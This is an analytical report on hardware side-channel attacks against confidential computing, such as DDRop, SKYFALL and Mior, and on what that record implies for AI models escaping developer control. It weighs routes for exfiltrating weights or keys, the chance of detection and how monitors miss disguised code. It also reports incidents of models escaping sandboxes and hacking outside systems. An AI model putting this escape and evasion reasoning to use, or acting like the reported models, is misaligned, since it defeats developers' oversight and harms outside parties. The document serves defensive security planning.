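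The DDRop team showed the theft of a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode, not in its optional stronger mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The forged attestation works in both modes, though, and a customer who trusts it might send secrets to the attacker's machine.

SKYFALL is a Spectre-class attack on AMD processors that doesn't require physical access to the machine. It lets the operator's software recover data the processor has left in its cache. *SKYFALL*, the researchers' summary, lists three kinds of data they obtained: the saved state of a protected virtual machine, decrypted AMD updates to the processor's internal code, and protected firmware memory.

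The most valuable item stolen was a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers had altered that machine to pause when the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could use an existing technique to reach the same moment without altering the machine. Until somebody demonstrates that, the theft belongs at the first level.

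The same article describes Mior, another attack on SEV-SNP, which misdirects the processor's security setup while the server starts. Mior shows how reliable an attack can be when the attacker controls the machine, although it is neither a side channel nor a fault attack in the usual sense.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| DDRop | Operating software and firmware, plus one brief visit | A victim's memory and a forged attestation, on Intel TDX |
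| SKYFALL | Operating software | A victim's saved state, including a disk key, and internal AMD code and firmware data |
| Mior | Operating software, firmware and an add-in device such as a graphics card | A victim's memory, with the power to change it, and a forged attestation |

Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. That puts its true success rate above 99.7 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, but only for the one processor the team tested. The team believes two earlier processor generations may also be vulnerable but had no suitable equipment to check.

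### Whether physical attacks should count

AMD and Intel treat software attacks very differently from physical attacks. For SKYFALL and Mior, AMD issued fixes dated August 2026 and planned further firmware for server makers in November and December. For TEE.fail, AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it does not promise that SEV-SNP will resist physical attacks. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks were out of scope for its products.

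In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same answer to an earlier report from De Meulemeester and others. AMD's technical documents state this limit, so customers who read them know what AMD has promised. Protection against interposers would also be hard to add to servers already in use, because the hardware was designed without a check that data is current.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that customers buy confidential computing to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the servers. They suggest that a technician could install the interposer board, that someone could plant it during delivery, or that police could compel access. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of them work, had already reported in 2025 that an earlier interposer, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros. At that price, the remaining obstacle for an attacker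 is getting physical access to the server.

A security guarantee that excludes physical attacks is of some use to a cloud customer but very little to users of a blockchain that lets anyone join. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a business to lose, and a dishonest technician there would also need control of the server's software. On an open blockchain, the attacker may keep the server at home.

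The forum post quotes WireTap's researchers advising networks not to let just anyone run a trusted node. Flashbots is designing a system that would accept only machines in approved data centres. Both measures should help, but they bring back the need to trust whoever runs the data centre.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, acknowledges vulnerabilities and a lack of security certifications in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), but still considers the technology a significant extra layer of defence. This is the most reasonable reading of the evidence, because an operator who must fit an interposer or build SKYFALL has far more work to do than one who can read a customer's memory directly.

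### Why pirates used these attacks and cloud operators apparently have not

None of these publications reports a theft from a real confidential-computing customer. This is weak evidence that no thefts have happened, because an operator can attack without alerting the victim, as DDRop showed. Television pirates were much easier to detect because they needed thousands of customers and so had to advertise, which let DirecTV buy their products.

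Motive probably matters too. A cloud company caught spying on its customers could lose most of them, while a pirate had nothing to lose by angering DirecTV. Most virtual machines also have no protection from their operator, which reduces the number of worthwhile targets. Mior's discoverers point out that their attack gives an operator no new capability against these machines.

The television and console cases suggest that hardware attacks are not too delicate for ordinary criminals. Specialists developed each method once, and people with no expertise then bought it as a chip or a box. Those buyers had unlimited time with a device of a known model, which a Rowhammer or Spectre attacker usually lacks. They also had a reason to attack the hardware, because inducing a fault was often the easiest way in when a card or console had no software flaw left to exploit.

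## What the record implies for AI escape routes

Like the console owners, an AI system trying to escape from its developer's computers would start with access to its target, because it would already be running on that hardware. But it couldn't choose the machine, fit a circuit board or practise on a spare, as they could, and a failed attempt might alert the developer.

Escape can mean that a model copies its own weights to an outside computer, or that it reaches the internet from a system its developer meant to isolate. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A leak may involve far less data than the weights, since a password fits in a few bytes. Specialists disagree about how much of the effort to prevent escapes and leaks should go into side channels and other hardware effects.

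### The case for planning around unknown effects

The researchers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used software that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm. The software tried many arrangements of transistors and kept the ones that came closest. One arrangement seemed to work, but it was picking up radio waves from other computers in the room instead of generating the rhythm itself, according to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*. Bird and Layzell had not supplied an antenna, so the circuit used the metal tracks on its board as one.

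The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold this story in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of a search process finding a solution its designers had never considered. He also suggested putting a confined AI inside metal mesh to stop it from sending radio signals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would defeat humanity, probably by means nobody had foreseen. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to contain such an AI "a dicey affair". Some engineers already plan for this. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for isolating dangerous AI systems, calls for engineers to develop processors, memory and isolating software together, partly to prevent side-channel leaks.

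The evolved circuit is good evidence that even a blind search can exploit physical effects that experts don't expect, but weaker evidence that an AI could escape this way. Bird and Layzell's software could rearrange the circuit and measure the result of every change, whereas an AI on a server has to use a finished processor and may never learn whether anybody received its signal. The circuit also only had to relay an oscillation already present in the room, which is easier than transmitting secret data.

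### The case for starting with ordinary failures

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. One is side channels, including TEMPEST attacks. Others include stolen passwords, misconfigured systems, bribery and armed break-ins. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff at leading AI companies.

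These experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital break-ins, and they agreed that insiders were a serious danger. RAND singled out side channels and one other method for the range of opinions they drew. The same disagreement runs through the debate over Spectre, and among these experts it persisted regardless of whether they had access to secret information.

The ordinary failures cited in the report exposed much more data than researchers have extracted through any side channel. In 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access link gave more permission than its creator intended. In a collection of more than 20,000 American data breaches, over 11 percent involved an organisation disclosing information by mistake. One expert told RAND that even on isolated classified networks with automatic tests for leaks, unintended communication happened about 300 times a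 year.

RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time was permanently leaked. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and both leaks apparently began with someone who had legitimate access to the files.

RAND later applied the same method to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and reports the judgments of 20 experts on which attackers could use each one. The experts judged that every class of attacker, including an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, could feasibly use exposed passwords, wrong settings, former employees and deception of staff. These methods require little skill because they succeed mainly through the defender's failures. The experts worried most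 about people, including employees who give away too much in conversation.

Such surveys are less useful for judging AI escape routes because the experts were rating human attackers. Their experience comes from discovered break-ins, and RAND warns that a count of detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the public never learns of most attacks by well-resourced states. Side channels may therefore be more common than the public record suggests, but so may bribery and advanced software attacks, and the report gives no indication which of these the record undercounts most.

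### Whether physical limits would hold

Two other RAND researchers, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, answer Yudkowsky and Soares directly in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They argue that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They hypothesise that defences built on these limits could slow an AI down and make people more likely to notice what it is doing, but they don't claim that perfect containment is possible.

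In one illustration, two people want to exchange a secret message while an AI tries to read it. As the AI becomes more capable, they add defences: they move their keys off the network, shield their equipment against radio leaks, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message. No amount of intelligence can break this encryption if both copies of the key stay secret and nobody reuses them.

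*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people have already defeated such safeguards. It says that the Stuxnet malware crossed an air gap, that an AI could manipulate people to get past shielding or encryption, and that "little bandwidth may be needed".

Most of these examples fit RAND's view better than Bostrom's. Stuxnet is one of the toolkits that crossed air gaps on USB drives, and manipulating an employee requires no knowledge of electronics. Yudkowsky's best-known demonstration, the AI box experiment, also relied on persuasion. He played a confined superintelligence and often talked the other person into releasing it. Only the remark about bandwidth concerns side channels, and whether it is right depends on what the AI is trying to send.

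Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a separate problem, confusingly calling them "side channels" because they offer a way around the technical defences. They propose requiring several people to approve anything dangerous, which the forum reply describes as the strongest part of the RAND work. If an AI had a 30 percent chance of persuading any one employee, and three employees decided independently, its chance of persuading all three would be 0.3³, or about 3 percent. The true figure would probably be higher, because colleagues talk to one another and an argument that convinces one may convince the rest.

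### What cheaper skill changes

The record of real attacks reflects the costs that human attackers face. An AI that supplies expertise and patience would lower those costs.

AI has already made ordinary software flaws easier to find. Finding them used to be slow, expensive work for experts, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS. For most of 2025, reported discoveries by AI numbered in the single or double digits. In February 2026, one Anthropic model found more than 500 flaws, and the company says its later Mythos model has found thousands of serious ones.

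Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it (building a working attack) in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into full control over what a program does, which previous models could rarely do.

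The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but those organisations had also received a lot of free AI use to search for them. In curl, a heavily checked networking program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

These results only partly apply to hardware attacks. Epoch's benchmarks cover browsers, operating systems, websites and simulated networks, and none is devoted to Rowhammer, Spectre or emanations. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said the model had found no entirely new classes of flaw, which are the subject of Bostrom's argument. But Epoch tested models from the spring of 2026, so its figures probably understate what the best systems can do by December.

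Developers and users can also make a model more persistent by giving it more computing power. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found that extra computing power alone can make an existing model significantly better at hacking unaided. The article also reported that such models worked best with a skilled person in charge, which an AI trying to escape would normally not have.

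Cheaper skill does not automatically favour hardware attacks, because it makes the alternatives cheaper too. Suppose a secret is worth *V* to an attacker, a hardware attack succeeds with probability *p*ₕ at cost *c*ₕ, and an ordinary attack succeeds with probability *p*ₒ at cost *c*ₒ. The hardware attack is the better choice only if

*p*ₕ*V* − *c*ₕ > *p*ₒ*V* − *c*ₒ

In an invented example, a secret is worth $1 million. A hardware attack costs $500,000 and works 10 percent of the time, so it loses $400,000 on average. An ordinary attack costs $20,000 and works 30 percent of the time, so it gains $280,000 on average. If AI makes both 100 times cheaper, the hardware attack becomes worth doing, with an average gain of $95,000, but the ordinary attack is still the better choice because it gains almost $300,000.

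As both costs approach zero, the choice depends almost entirely on which attack is more likely to work. In the example, the attacker would switch to hardware only if better defences cut the ordinary attack's success rate to below about 9.5 percent. An attacker with very cheap labour might also try both. The lack of recorded hardware attacks is therefore weak evidence of what AI systems would attempt once cost no longer mattered, though it is some evidence of what they would choose while easier methods still worked.

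### An attacker that starts inside

Developers let many AI systems write and test code on the developers' computers, so these systems start with access that an outside attacker must first gain.

Running on the developer's hardware gives a model only a limited advantage in a side-channel attack. If the model only answers questions, the developer's software chooses which instructions the processor runs. A model that can run code usually does so in a sandbox, a restricted environment that is often on a different machine from the one holding the weights. A Spectre-class attack from the sandbox could at best reach secrets on the same physical processor, so the model would gain nothing from it if the developer keeps nothing valuable there.

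Graphics processors, which do most of the computation for large models, can also leak data between users. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read data another had left in a graphics processor's memory, potentially including a model's weights or answers. Again, the attacking program had to share hardware with the program whose data it read.

The table compares what greater skill could contribute with what an AI might gain from its position.

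| Precondition | Could skill supply it? | Could running inside the developer's system supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge of the hardware | Yes | Partly, by revealing which hardware is in use |
| A program on the right processor | Sometimes | Yes, if the AI can run code there |
| A weakness that nobody has blocked | Skill may find one but can't put one there | No |
| A neighbour with a useful secret | No | Only if the developer put one there |
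| Memory without effective error correction | No | Only if the developer bought it |
| A receiver within range | No | No |

The weakness in the third row is the hardest to judge. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that specialists trusted, and VUSec needed only a few hours of reading to find the opening that Google had missed. An AI could do much more of this reading, so its skill would raise the share of machines on which some attack works, but nobody has measured by how much.

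The last row matters most for air gaps. An AI inside a sealed computer can't build a receiver in the corridor, however clever it is. A device already there might happen to work as one, since Bird and Layzell's circuit showed that an ordinary circuit board can pick up radio, but it would also have to record the signal and pass it on to somebody who could use it.

### Patience and the risk of discovery

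A patient attacker can repeat an attempt, but only until somebody notices. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, leads to discovery with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

P(success before discovery) = *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and nobody is watching, the attacker will eventually succeed. If each attempt also has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the chance of ever succeeding is about 17 percent. Being willing to make more attempts doesn't raise that figure, because the attacker is usually caught first.

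For Spectre-class attacks, the chance of detection, *q*, may be very low, since neither Amazon's nor Google's monitoring raised an alarm during months of tests. Rowhammer can crash the machine or fill an error log, so *q* should be higher for it if somebody investigates the cause.

An AI developer can also record every command its model issues and have people or other software check them before they run, whereas a cloud company usually tries not to look at what its customers are doing. Code that repeatedly opens the same rows of memory, or times thousands of memory reads, would be unusual in an accounting task. A capable model might disguise such code, and a monitor can miss it, as Cloudflare's did. But the attack would have to get past a check that none of the experiments on commercial clouds included.

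Discovery may also be a bigger setback for an AI than for a criminal. A human attacker who is detected can often try again from another account. But if a developer catches a model attacking the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, study what it did and change the next version.

### Keys are small and weights are large

RAND put the weights of the largest models at terabytes in 2024 and expected them to grow. At 12 bits a second, the speed of the second Cloudflare attack, one terabyte would take

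8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 12 bits per second ≈ 6.7 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 21,000 years

The table adds two faster methods from earlier sections and, for comparison, an ordinary network connection. The page of text has 3,000 characters.

| Method | Speed | 256-bit key | One page of text | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Cloudflare attack | 12 bits a second | 21 seconds | 33 minutes | 21,000 years |
| VMScape | 256 bits a second | 1 second | 94 seconds | 990 years |
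| PowerHammer | 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds | 24 seconds | 250 years |
| Network connection | 1 billion bits a second | Instant | Instant | 2.2 hours |

Better engineering is unlikely to close a gap this large. Moving a terabyte in 30 days requires about 3.1 million bits a second, roughly 3,000 times the speed of PowerHammer. Even if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size, the Cloudflare method would still need more than 5,000 years. Running 1,000 copies of the attack at once on the full terabyte would take 21 years. A partial copy of the weights might be enough for a thief, but RAND treats its usefulness as an open question.

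A side channel could still reveal a small secret, such as the key that controls access to the weights, as *Picking AI's brain*, a summary of the 2024 RAND report by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out. But the terabyte of weights would then have to leave over an ordinary connection, where their size helps the defender. If the developer limited outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, sending out a terabyte would take 1,000 days, even for someone with every key.

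Many valuable research insights are also small enough to fit into a short description, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They conclude that defending against visual and audio surveillance is a high priority for anyone protecting research, although such surveillance is only a minor step in stealing weights. An AI could pass on a research result or a password slowly and still finish within an hour.

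The forum reply's claim that little bandwidth may be needed therefore holds for messages, keys and ideas, but not for a model that has to send its own weights out through a hardware leak.

### What public AI incidents have involved

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model designed to work unattended for very long periods had escaped its sandbox through a software flaw. Earlier models had given up in the same situation. The company suspended access to the model, wrote new tests based on what it had observed, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. The incident is direct evidence that persistence matters, but the model escaped through a software flaw rather than a hardware side channel.

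The next month, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. The model had reached the internet because of a setup error by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November.

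No public account of an AI incident appears to describe a model using a hardware side channel. The two incidents with a published cause involved a software flaw and a wrong setting, both of which are on RAND's lists of ordinary failures. Two cases are too few to establish a rate. Even if they were a random sample, up to 78 percent of all such incidents could involve hardware, at the 95 percent confidence level. They aren't a random sample, because companies can report only the incidents they detect, and a Spectre-class leak would be harder to detect than an unexpected connection to the internet.

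The incidents show that ordinary routes were open at well-funded companies in 2026. A model that can use such a route doesn't need a side-channel attack, so the incidents provide little evidence about what the same models would have tried if the software and settings had been sound.

### What guidance asks of AI facilities

RAND's reports set out five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop an amateur with up to $1,000. Level 4 should stop an operation with about 100 specialists, a year and $10 million, and level 5 should stop one with 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion. The first two levels are mostly basic good practice.

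Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include isolated facilities shielded against emanations only among the measures for the top levels, 4 and 5, alongside government-style vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel. They expect these measures to change how a company works and think some may be impossible without government help. Reserving shielding for these levels fits the record, in which the known users of emanation attacks are intelligence services.

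An AI attacker doesn't fit neatly on RAND's scale, which defines its levels by staff, money, time and access to things such as a state's communications networks. A very capable model might have the skill of 1,000 specialists but no budget, no human agents and no way to put equipment near the target. A developer that considered only skill would prepare for level 5, but one that considered what the model could physically reach might decide that a strong sandbox mattered more than shielded walls.

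The advice to deal with ordinary failures first doesn't mean that hardware can wait. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the highest levels of security to plan now for whatever takes longest, including buildings and checks on suppliers. Shielding a finished data centre takes longer than correcting a wrong setting, which a company can do in an afternoon. OpenAI has recently worked on more immediate tasks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in one stage of training while the company strengthened its research environments, attacked them to test them, and extended its monitoring.

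Complete protection against physical channels may be more achievable than Bostrom's example suggests. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the number of independent physical channels is finite and that a defender can cover them all. The source is notable because Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and Soares leads it. The post acknowledges that this is a strong claim and asks readers to look for mistakes. It also notes that the lowest radio frequencies can pass through a metal cage but can carry very little information.

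The claim is most convincing for signals that have to leave a room. A shielded room weakens a radio signal whichever component sends or receives it, even one that nobody could have predicted, such as the tracks on Bird and Layzell's board that acted as an antenna. The defender needs to know which kinds of signal are physically possible, but doesn't need to identify every part that might produce one.

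Leaks are much harder to prevent inside a shared processor, because programs share dozens of components and researchers keep finding new ways for those components to leak data. A developer can't physically separate two programs that use the same cache, but it can run a model's sandbox on its own machine and keep keys, weights and other customers' data off that machine, so that even an undiscovered leak wouldn't expose them.
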